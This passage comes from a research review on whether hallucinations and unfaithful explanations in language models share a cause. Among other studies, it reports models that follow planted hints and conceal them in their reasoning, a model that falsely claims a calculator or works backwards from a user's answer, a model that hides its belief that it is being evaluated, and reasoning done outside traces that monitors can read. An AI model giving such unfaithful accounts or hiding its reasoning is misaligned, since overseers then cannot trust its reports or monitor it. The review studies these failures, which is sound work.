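One explanation is that attributions shift toward whatever the researchers disturb. When they disturbed the prefix, its share rose, and when they disturbed the source, the source's share rose. This makes the natural hallucinations studied by Dale and colleagues better evidence than either kind of artificial one. They support the idea that hallucinations rely little on the source, but the evidence is clear only for the most extreme cases.

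Xu and colleagues found a better indicator in how the contributions change during the translation. A good translation draws on different source words at different points, whereas a hallucinating model keeps drawing on the same ones. They measure this by dividing the translation into short segments, averaging the source contributions within each segment and calculating the cosine similarity between neighbouring segments. The similarity is 1 if both segments draw on the source words in the same proportions.

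On average, this similarity was more than two standard deviations higher in fluent hallucinations than in good translations, and more than three higher in repetitive ones. The researchers built a small detector that used this similarity and the relative contributions of the first and last few source words, but not the source's total contribution. They trained it only on hallucinations caused by damaged sentences, yet it reached an AUC of 91% on natural German-English translations and 97% on English-Chinese ones. Without the similarity measure, these figures fell to 77% and 80%.

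These test collections contained many hallucinations. On 10,000 ordinary news sentences, 9 of the 20 translations the detector ranked most suspicious were hallucinations, so the detector is useful for a first check but not reliable enough to act on alone.

Two studies report seemingly conflicting results on how concentrated source contributions are in hallucinations, but they measured concentration differently. Xu and colleagues averaged contributions over the whole translation and found that hallucinating models relied on a small part of the source, particularly its beginning. Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, looked at each word separately and found that contributions were more spread out in hallucinations. A good translation can focus on one source word at a time and still cover the whole sentence by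 the end, while a hallucination can draw on the same spread-out mix of source words throughout. Voita and colleagues also found spread-out, roughly constant contributions when they used unrelated prefixes.

The shared-cause claim therefore fits the translation evidence better if it concerns how a model uses its input, and not just how much. A model could draw heavily on the heart patient's record in every sentence of a report and still hallucinate if it always used his name and admission date but never his test results.

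### Training a model on its own attributions

Better evidence than such patterns would come from changing how a model uses its source and seeing whether hallucinations become rarer.

Tang and colleagues attempted this with a Romanian-English model. They continued its training with an extra penalty for spread-out attributions:

L = L_CE + 5 · H

L_CE is the standard training loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. H is the entropy of the source attributions, averaged over the words in the translation, and is highest when all source words contribute equally. For comparison, another copy of the model received the same additional training without the penalty.

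The data had no labels for hallucination, so the paper treated translations with very low human ratings as hallucinated. The data also had no reference translations, so the paper scored each output by translating it back into Romanian with Google Translate and measuring how many words and phrases the result shared with the original sentence, using a standard score called BLEU.

| Sentences | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
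|---|---|---|
| Rated very low before | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| Rated very high before | 35.3 | 44.9 |
| All | 28.9 | 38.3 |

The improvement is large (13.8 points), but sentences that the original model had already translated well also improved by 9.6 points, so much of the benefit was a general gain in translation quality. Tang and colleagues did not count hallucinations before and after, or report whether the penalty had made the attributions more concentrated. The experiment makes it plausible, but does not establish, that better-directed use of the source reduces hallucinations.

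Two studies, taken together, also suggest that translation models hallucinate less when they rely more on the source. These models normally learn only from correct prefixes, so they get no practice recovering from their own mistakes. Minimum risk training avoids this by having the model produce whole translations and training it to prefer the good ones. Wang and Sennrich found that this makes hallucinations rarer, and Voita and colleagues later found that it increases the source's contribution, especially after an unrelated prefix. Models also relied more on the source when they had more training data. However, another effect of minimum risk training, such as generally better translations, could be responsible for both the greater reliance on the source and the fewer hallucinations.

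None of these experiments bears on the intervention claim, that making explanations more faithful will lower hallucination, because they changed how a model uses its source without asking it to explain anything. Later researchers have rewarded models for grounded reasoning steps during training, which brings the training closer to the text that users read.

### Attributions for answers from documents

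Chatbots often answer questions from documents that a search system has retrieved. A chatbot can ignore these documents, as a translation model can ignore its source, but it also has many facts from training to fall back on. ReDeEP, an earlier detector, treats hallucination in these systems mainly as a conflict in which stored knowledge overrides the documents. In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked whether other parts of the model also contribute.

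One method divides the probability of each word in an answer among seven sources. Four are parts of the text: the question, the retrieved documents, the earlier words of the answer, and the word just before the predicted one. The other three are parts of the model: the initial representation of that word just before the predicted one, the feed-forward layers (which are thought to hold much of the model's stored knowledge), and a final rescaling of the internal values.

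A model builds up its prediction in steps. After each step, the method converts the model's internal values into word probabilities, as though the model stopped there. Suppose the word that the model eventually writes has a probability of 2% at the start, 30% after an attention layer, 25% after a feed-forward layer and 60% after the final rescaling. The starting point and the three steps then contribute 2, 28, −5 and 35 percentage points, which add up to 60. The method divides the attention layer's 28 points among the four parts of the text, largely according to how much attention each received.

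It is normal for a model to rely on stored knowledge for a word like "the" but suspicious for a name. Lu and colleagues therefore average the contributions separately for each part of speech, such as nouns, numbers and prepositions, and train a classifier on these averages to detect hallucinations. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers with known hallucinations, the classifier's AUC ranged from 79% for Llama 2 7B to 91% for Mistral 7B. It beat the strongest earlier method on three of the four models and was about level with it on Llama 3 8B.

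Some of the patterns fit the idea that hallucinations come from neglected input. For the Llama 2 models, an answer was more likely to contain a hallucination if the documents contributed little to its nouns. Others have no obvious connection with this idea. When the final rescaling contributed a lot to the numbers in an answer, a hallucination was more likely for Llama 2 7B but less likely for the 13B version of the same model. On Llama 3 8B, leaving out the rescaling lowered the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 5.8%. A cause common to all hallucinations should not have opposite effects in two sizes of one model, so the classifier must also be using patterns specific to each model.

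The method also does not fully separate the contributions of different parts of the text. When the model writes the tenth word of an answer, its internal values for the ninth may already contain information from the documents. The method attributes that information to the earlier words of the answer, so a low score for the documents does not prove that the model ignored them.

### Telling reading from remembering

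In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) ask more narrowly whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. They use a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal values.

To train one, they needed answers with a known origin, so they took passages from Wikipedia and first tested whether a model could name a person, place or other item without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so that the model had to remember it. If it could not, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it. The prompt then asked the model to complete a sentence with the name. The probe takes a weighted average h of the internal values from all layers and computes

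p = σ(w · h + b)

where p is the probability that the answer came from memory, the weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Using the internal values for the first word of the answer, the probe reached an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 is perfect) on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording only partly revealed whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. When Brink and colleagues paired questions that a model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, which shows that it does more than detect whether a passage is present.

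They then compared the probe's classifications with the correctness of the answers. When the model had learned the fact and the passage was irrelevant, answers that drew on the passage were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong than those from memory. When the model had not learned the fact but the passage contained it, answers from memory were about 30% more likely to be wrong than those that drew on the passage. These are relative increases, so if 20% of answers from the right source were wrong, up to about 34% of answers from the wrong source would be wrong in the first case and about 26% in the second.

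The larger effect came from relying too much on the input, which is the opposite of what the shared-cause claim describes. Both effects follow partly from logic, because an irrelevant passage cannot supply the right answer and a model cannot recall a fact it lacks. The 30% increase is surprisingly small, since a model that lacks a fact and ignores the passage should nearly always be wrong. Unless most answers were wrong anyway, the probe probably misclassified some answers that had used the passage.

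Many answers were wrong even though they came from the right source. A model can rely on the heart patient's record and still copy the wrong figure from it or combine two correct figures incorrectly. A lack of reliance on the source therefore cannot explain all hallucinations.

Kim, Kim and colleagues report in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* that when a document contradicts a model's memory, the model tends to rely on its memory if it is confident and to follow the document if the fact is less familiar. Ignoring the document is therefore likely to do the most harm when the model is confident but wrong or out of date, for example when a hospital has recently changed a well-known guideline.

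### A correlation of −0.863

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.863 between models' hallucination rates and the strength of the "contextual pathway", the paper's term for the internal links through which a model interprets a word correctly in its context. Taken at face value, this would be strong evidence that hallucination results from weak use of the input.

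One of their examples is a prompt in which someone at a concert sees a bass and asks whether it is a fish. Olmo 2 answered yes. To study such errors, Bhatia and colleagues combine several interpretability techniques into a network of concepts, with a strength for each link. The score is

strength of the correct contextual links / strength of all active links

If the link from the concert to the instrument had a strength of 0.3 and the link from "bass" to the fish 0.7, the score would be 0.3.

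To calculate this score, the researchers must already know which interpretation is correct. By their own account, the strength of a pathway also directly shapes the model's output probabilities. A model with a low score internally favours wrong interpretations, so it should be expected to give more wrong answers. The correlation is evidence that the tracing method picks up something relevant to the output, but it is much weaker evidence about why the model favours the wrong interpretation.

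The score does not measure reliance on the input either, because both interpretations start from words in the prompt. In another example, the prompt is about Elon Ganor, a lesser-known technology entrepreneur, but the model associates "Elon" and "tech" with Elon Musk. The model used the input but gave too much weight to two familiar words and too little to the surname.

The tracing suggests when an error becomes hard to reverse. When a Qwen 3 model misread the word "bank", its internal values began to drift from the river meaning towards the money meaning at layer 15, and the wrong reading had become stable by layer 28. But the correlation compares average scores with hallucination rates, so it is little help in identifying which individual answers to doubt. Bhatia and colleagues also did not compare the pathways with explanations that the models wrote, so the correlation cannot show whether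 hallucination is linked to unfaithful explanations.

### Citations as explanations

Citations are the only kind of explanation that users of document-based systems see all the time. When a chatbot cites a document after a claim, it implies that the document supports the claim (groundedness) and usually also that the claim came from the document (faithfulness). Wallat and colleagues' finding that models added up to 57% of citations after the fact concerns faithfulness. Their Berlin example would pass any check of whether the cited document supports the answer.

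Such citations are unfaithful even when the answer contains no hallucination. They fit the overlap claim, that unfaithful explanations are a kind of hallucination, because they make a false statement about the model by implying that it took its answer from the cited source. They offer little support for the prediction claim, since the answers can be correct. They can still put a doctor at risk of getting outdated advice. If a model recommends a treatment from memory and then finds a guideline that agrees, it may keep recommending the treatment after the guideline changes.

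The results from Brink and colleagues suggest that after-the-fact citation may be less common in some settings. When a model could have answered either from memory or from the passage, their probe attributed 87% of the answers to the passage. This doesn't contradict the 57% rate of after-the-fact citation that Wallat and colleagues reported, because that was the highest rate they found and the two studies used different models and tasks. But the results show that nobody should assume a single rate for all systems.

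A user can also ask a model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the reply in four models from the OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families. When the document stated that the capital of France is Paris, the models answered "Paris" and named the document as their source. When it stated only that snow had melted on the hills, they gave the same answer but named their own knowledge as the source.

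A model asked about the source of its answer might reread the document and check whether it contains the answer. Its reply would then be an after-the-fact justification, even if it happened to be right. To test for this, Afendulev and colleagues waited until a model had answered, then edited the internal values it had stored for the text before asking about the source. When they removed the document's stored values or replaced them with those of another document, none of the four models changed any of its replies, although the models could quote the replacement document when asked to.

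The researchers then left the document unchanged and replaced the stored values for the question and answer with those from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document. Every reply matched the run that supplied the new values. The reply therefore depends on traces the model left while answering, as a faithful report requires.

It is still unclear whether the traces show that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available when it answered. All the models already knew the capital of France, and the researchers counted "document" as the expected reply whenever the document contained the answer, whether or not the model needed it. A citation for Berlin could likewise reflect only that a relevant document was available. The researchers also discarded runs with unexpected answers or replies, so their results don't show how often such reports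 are accurate.

Afendulev and colleagues also linked the use of a document to the model's report about it. In the two smaller models, they calculated the average difference between the stored values in runs with a supporting document and in runs with an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting this difference after the answer changed nearly all the replies about the source. Doing the same while the model was answering often changed which source it used, even when the prompt had told it to use the original source. For instance, if the document claimed that the capital of France is Tokyo, the model could switch from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edits moved 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document to memory, and 85% and 73%, respectively, from memory to the document.

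This comes closest of these studies to measuring both halves of the shared-cause claim, but it doesn't clearly support the claim. If the same internal values influence both the choice of source and the report, a model that relies less on a document may also correctly report that it answered from memory. Its explanation would then be just as faithful. Steering the answer and then asking the model about its source would test this directly. To test for hallucination as well, the experiment would need questions that neither the document nor the model's memory can answer, because the document supports "Tokyo" and "Paris" is true.

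## Claude models given planted hints, and the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku

People often mention the answer they expect when they ask a chatbot a question, and the model may give that answer because they mentioned it. The hint test measures how often a model reports this influence. Researchers ask a question with and without a suggested answer, pick out the cases where the model switches to the suggestion, and check whether its reasoning trace gives the suggestion as a reason. The test resembles the word-insertion tests, except that the inserted text suggests a particular answer.

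### How often models admit using a hint

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the test to a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues, who added biases to prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning never mentioned the bias.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. By Young's account, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned using it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint were longer than traces that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't for brevity. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more, their traces mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

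Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, with 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. One kind only moved that option to the top of the list, which rarely worked, and Young left it out of the admission rates. With the other five, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the traces from these cases openly depended on the hint.

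The table also gives the results of a looser procedure, which accepted any trace containing telltale phrases such as "the professor believes" and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Admitted (Claude Sonnet 4) | Admitted (looser procedure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
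| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two procedures differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion. In over 40% of those cases, the trace passed the looser procedure, but Claude judged that it did not rely on the professor's opinion. Most of these traces probably mentioned the professor and then argued for the answer as if the model had worked it out independently. A doctor who read such a trace would learn that somebody had made a suggestion, but not that the model chose its answer because of it.

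Young concludes that models are least likely to admit giving in to social pressure and most likely to admit breaking rules, perhaps because their training encourages them to flag misconduct. That conclusion depends on the judge, since under the looser procedure models admit following the professor's opinion most often. The ranking of models also changes with the judge, although Young describes it as stable. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the looser procedure (98.9%) but seventh when Claude was the judge (68.3%). Claude rated DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale highest (89.9%) and Seed-1.6-Flash lowest (39.7%). Model size explained very little of the variation.

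These figures also don't show that open models are more honest than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in the first and 74.8% in the second. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was different, and the model itself may have changed between the studies.

Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, because a model can change its answer after any small change to the prompt. Moving the hinted option to the top of the list barely hints at the answer, yet it produced 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 switches in the table's first row happened by chance, and none of those traces credited the hint, the admission rate for the remaining 464 would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

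Most users read only the final answer, which mentions the hint much less often than the trace does. A rough keyword search found a mention in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt had asked the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons.

### Leaving out a reason and inventing one

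A trace can fail the hint test without containing a false statement. Suppose the prompt about the heart patient added that a cardiologist considers his risk low, and the model changed its rating from high to low. The model might leave out the cardiologist and write that the patient's blood pressure is normal, which is true and may have played a small part. Or it might write that it had calculated a ten-year risk of 4% when it hadn't.

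Only the invented calculation clearly fits the claim that unfaithful explanations are a kind of hallucination. Admission rates combine the two failures, so a rate of 25% does not mean that the other 75% of traces contain inventions. Many of those traces probably do contain some error, because the hints in Young's experiment pointed to wrong options, and a trace that argues for a wrong option on its merits must go wrong somewhere. But the error could be an honest mistake in reasoning rather than an invention, and telling which it is requires some knowledge of what the model was computing.

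### Tracing a computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, to see how it invents facts and reasoning.

A model's basic units, its neurons, are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, which approximates that part's calculations with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a sum that ends in 5. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features raised or lowered one another, and drew the result as a network, called an attribution graph, leading from the prompt to the answer.

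For example, the model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Dallas was also connected directly to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers strengthened or suppressed features in the real model and observed what it wrote. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

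The same method can check whether an explanation describes a step that the model took. In one medical case, a pregnant woman had high blood pressure, a headache, nausea and severe pain in the upper right abdomen, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, explaining that her case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt had not mentioned preeclampsia, but the graph contained features for it. The pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by those for blood pressure. The explanation named a real intermediate step, since suppressing the preeclampsia features made the model ask about decreased appetite instead, a symptom of the gallbladder disorders it had also been considering.

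In another case, the model chose to ask a tired, breathless man with swollen ankles about chest pain, and explained that the answer could change the diagnosis and reveal an immediate danger to his life. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether either reason had influenced the choice.

### How a familiar name leads to an invented fact

When a prompt isn't formatted as a conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", a reasonable guess about a name it didn't recognize. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

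Lindsey and colleagues traced this caution to a group of "can't answer" features, which promote an apology. The conversation format activates them by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. To answer, the model has to suppress them. When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated more general features for known people and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

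When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model hallucinated an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes made it reply with words such as "Hypothetical".

The model can make a similar mistake without any interference. When a user asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated some of the features for known people and known answers, though more weakly than Jordan's had. This was apparently enough to suppress the apology, even though the model could not name one of his papers. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer. It had also declined when asked about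 Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

This account complements Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why a model that has learned the statistics of text will produce plausible errors. The graphs suggest how an assistant trained to withhold such guesses can still give one. In the Karpathy case, the model recognized the person and responded as if it also knew the fact.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude, however, that they found only part of the mechanism. They had to change features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. They also leave open how the model usually judges whether it knows an answer, since the "known answer" features respond to more than familiar names.

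### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps, and its graph shows two parallel routes to the answer. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other uses the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

When a user asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes. The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the graph shows no carrying, and the explanation omits an estimate that appears in the graph.

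The researchers attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the one. It learned to add through whatever internal changes made its predictions more accurate, and these did not have to follow the schoolbook method. This strongly supports the suspicion that models describe their decisions as a person would.

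The model's statement that it "carried the 1" was a false account of what it had done, but this would be hard to detect from its outputs alone. The explanation's arithmetic is correct, and it accurately predicts the model's other answers, because carrying the one and combining the two routes give the same sum. Changing 36 to 37 would not reveal the error. Because the explanation is false, it fits the overlap claim, but the model's correct answer counts against the prediction claim that poor explanations signal bad answers.

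### Working backwards from a hinted answer

Lindsey and colleagues also compared three reasoning traces from maths problems. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it using the square root of 64, as expected, and the trace was faithful.

The second required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model seems to have guessed. It may have improved its guess, for instance by favouring values near 1 or −1, which are the most common for cosines of random numbers.

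In the third trace, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user mentioned that they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model now gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it had worked backwards from the hinted 4, dividing it by the 5 it was about to multiply by, but the trace presented 0.8 as a step towards the answer.

Two further experiments support this reading. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the user suggested a different answer, the trace always arrived at that answer instead. In the square root problem, by contrast, different suggestions caused some second-guessing, but the model always got the root right.

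The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so the third trace contains two false claims, one about mathematics and one about how the model obtained the number. Both come from the same backwards step. This is the clearest example in the study of an unfaithful explanation that is also a hallucination. An ordinary hint test would have recorded only whether the trace admitted using the user's answer.

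### Are the mechanisms the same?

In all three failures, the model lacked the information it needed (a paper by Karpathy, how it had done an addition, the value of a cosine) and wrote something plausible instead. The traced mechanisms differed, though. The invented paper involved a misfire in the features that control whether the model answers. The false account of addition accompanied a calculation that had worked correctly. In the third maths problem, the model derived a false number from the user's hint.

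Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the circuits that assess whether the model knows an answer may be separate from those that produce the answer. In the addition example, the model's ability to explain was also separate from its ability to add. Hallucinations and unfaithful explanations could then both arise because one part of the model describes or assesses another without reliable access to it. That would be a shared cause in a broad sense, but two examples cannot show that the same features are involved. A direct test would be to alter the "known answer" features and check whether the model still claimed to have carried the one or used a calculator.

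The examples don't support the usual form of the shared-cause claim, that both failures come from relying too little on the input. The model used both numbers when it added 36 and 59. In the cosine problem, it relied too heavily on one part of the prompt, the user's answer. The question about Karpathy included no source text for the model to neglect, and the misfire began with a name in the prompt.

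The maths problems support the prediction claim slightly better. The calculation was correct in the faithful trace, while the numbers in the two unfaithful traces had no proper basis. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the model reasoned unfaithfully because the cosine was too hard for it. If that is generally true, an unfaithful trace could be a useful warning sign on hard problems, although the difficulty would be causing both the bad reasoning and the bad answer. The addition example shows that the warning can also be a false alarm.

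The Karpathy experiment is indirect evidence about the intervention claim, which is that making explanations more faithful will lower hallucination. The researchers suppressed features inside the model, which stopped it from inventing a paper but did not improve any of its explanations. A developer might therefore be able to reduce this kind of hallucination in a model that still describes its arithmetic incorrectly.

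### What a few traced examples can establish

A traced example can show that a mechanism exists in one model, for one prompt, but not how common it is. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published a selection of their successes. Even in those cases, their graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also chose the unfaithful traces with a clear idea of what they would find, which is easier than searching ordinary conversations for unknown problems.

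Like other attributions, these graphs can be unfaithful. Parts of the model's activity that the substitute fails to reproduce appear in the graph as uninterpreted errors. A calculation's absence from a graph is therefore weaker evidence than its presence. For example, there is better evidence that the model worked backwards from 4 to 0.8 than that it did no calculation behind its claim to have used a calculator. Experiments on the real model help mainly when they change what it writes. The method can guarantee some of the predicted effects on other features, so observing those effects proves little.

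The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show what the model did with the user's 4 but not why it attended to the 4, which is a serious gap for hint tests. Lindsey and colleagues suspected a general tendency to please the user or to use hints, but their method could not show it. Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) described a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and add these explanations to the graphs. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, developed another method for tracing why a model attends where it does.

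Other researchers read a model's internal state without tracing every step. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal numerical values in words and another to reconstruct the values from the description. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithfulness, so these descriptions need independent checks too. In preliminary work, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented the J++ lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions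 had.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. It now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

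One reason for the change is that, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's traces less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the hint test, a model that can work backwards from the hint without writing anything down leaves no false step for a reader to find. Anthropic's team therefore wants to improve and deploy monitors that inspect the model's internal values directly.

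## Describing images that were never supplied

Models that accept images often describe one that was never supplied, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, reported that both chatbots invented unsettling pictures when asked to restore a photo that nobody had attached. These failures are useful for studying explanations because it is clear, without looking inside the model, that it saw no picture.

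### Phantom-0

For the Phantom-0 test in *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to models without attaching any pictures. A model's "mirage rate" is the share of its responses that, as judged by GPT-5, neither mention the missing picture nor express uncertainty. The models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants, and all had average rates above 60%.

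The models invented specific details. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro replied "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each citing structures that a textbook would mention.

The problem got worse when the researchers gave the models a common instruction to base their statements on the visual evidence. Most of the rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The models detected missing pictures more often in ordinary chat apps than through developer interfaces, but this advantage disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1".

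Asadi and colleagues use "hallucination" for invented details about something real, and "mirage" for cases where the model invents the thing itself and reasons from it. The distinction is useful for designing tests. This report still counts mirages as hallucinations, because a claim like "the slide shows heart muscle" has no basis in the input or the world when no slide was supplied.

### A bias towards disease

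Suppose the heart patient's doctor uploads his electrocardiogram (ECG) and the upload fails without warning. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a missing ECG. They did the same for a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a pathology slide and a photo of a mole. "Normal" and responses without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but answers naming a disease, taken together, clearly outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

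Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that a model without a picture answers as if it had the most likely picture for that question. Pictures get into training data because they show something noteworthy, so the invented one tends to show a disease. The prompt may also have contributed, since it asked for a "final diagnosis" and falsely stated that there was an attachment. This test used only one model, and GPT-5's invented chest X-ray in Phantom-0 was normal.

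### High scores without pictures

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding, with and without the pictures, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical tests at the upper end.

These figures overstate how much the models could infer from the text, because random guessing also gets some answers right. MedXpertQA-MM, a medical test, has five options per question, so guessing would get 20% right. That is nearly a third of GPT-5.1's accuracy with images (65.5%).

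The paper also states how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the tests. Dividing by their accuracy with images gives these scores:

| Model | MicroVQA (microscopy) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 67% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 75% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47% | 49% | 55% |

Without the images, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy, so it either relied more on them or declined to answer more often. Its results on the first two tests also conflict with the paper's statement that every model scored more points without images than it gained from having them.

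To make the comparison fairer, the researchers removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each test. With images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% on the full MicroVQA test to 15.4% on the remaining questions. Some drop was inevitable because this procedure also removes easy questions and lucky guesses. But 15.4% is worse than random guessing among five options. The wording of these questions probably suggests a wrong answer, which the model often chose even when it had the image.

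The most extreme result came from a model that cannot accept images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The image models had not had this training, so the result mainly shows that the questions contain patterns that reveal the answers.

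The text-only model also wrote explanations, and the researchers could not distinguish some of them from the reference explanations. No X-ray finding it cited could have contributed to its answer, even if the real X-ray showed that finding. These explanations fit the overlap claim because they state a false cause, but they count against the prediction claim because the answers were usually right.

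### Telling the model to guess

Researchers often identify questions that don't need a picture by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the picture without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three tests when told to guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in 23 when told to guess, higher in five and the same in two.

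The researchers infer that the model has two ways of answering. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from obvious clues in the question. When it behaves as though a picture were present, it also uses subtler patterns learned from similar questions. If the model has learned patterns specific to particular tests, naming the test in the prompt should help it, and doing so did raise Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without pictures.

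The evidence for two modes is still thin. It comes from one model, and the added sentence also asked for a reason, which may have affected the answers. Nobody examined GPT-5.1's internals, and Asadi and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as inferential.

Whatever the mechanism, greater accuracy did not mean greater honesty here. GPT-5.1 was right more often when it had not been told that the picture was missing, even though an answer presented as a guess from the question is more truthful about its basis than one that describes an imaginary scan.

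### Removing the picture instead of reading the trace

Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in reasoning traces that models wrote with and without images. This was their impression, not the result of a blind test, but it is plausible. A trace about a real ECG and a trace about an imaginary one can use the same terms and reach the same diagnosis. A doctor therefore cannot tell from reading a trace whether it is based on the ECG.

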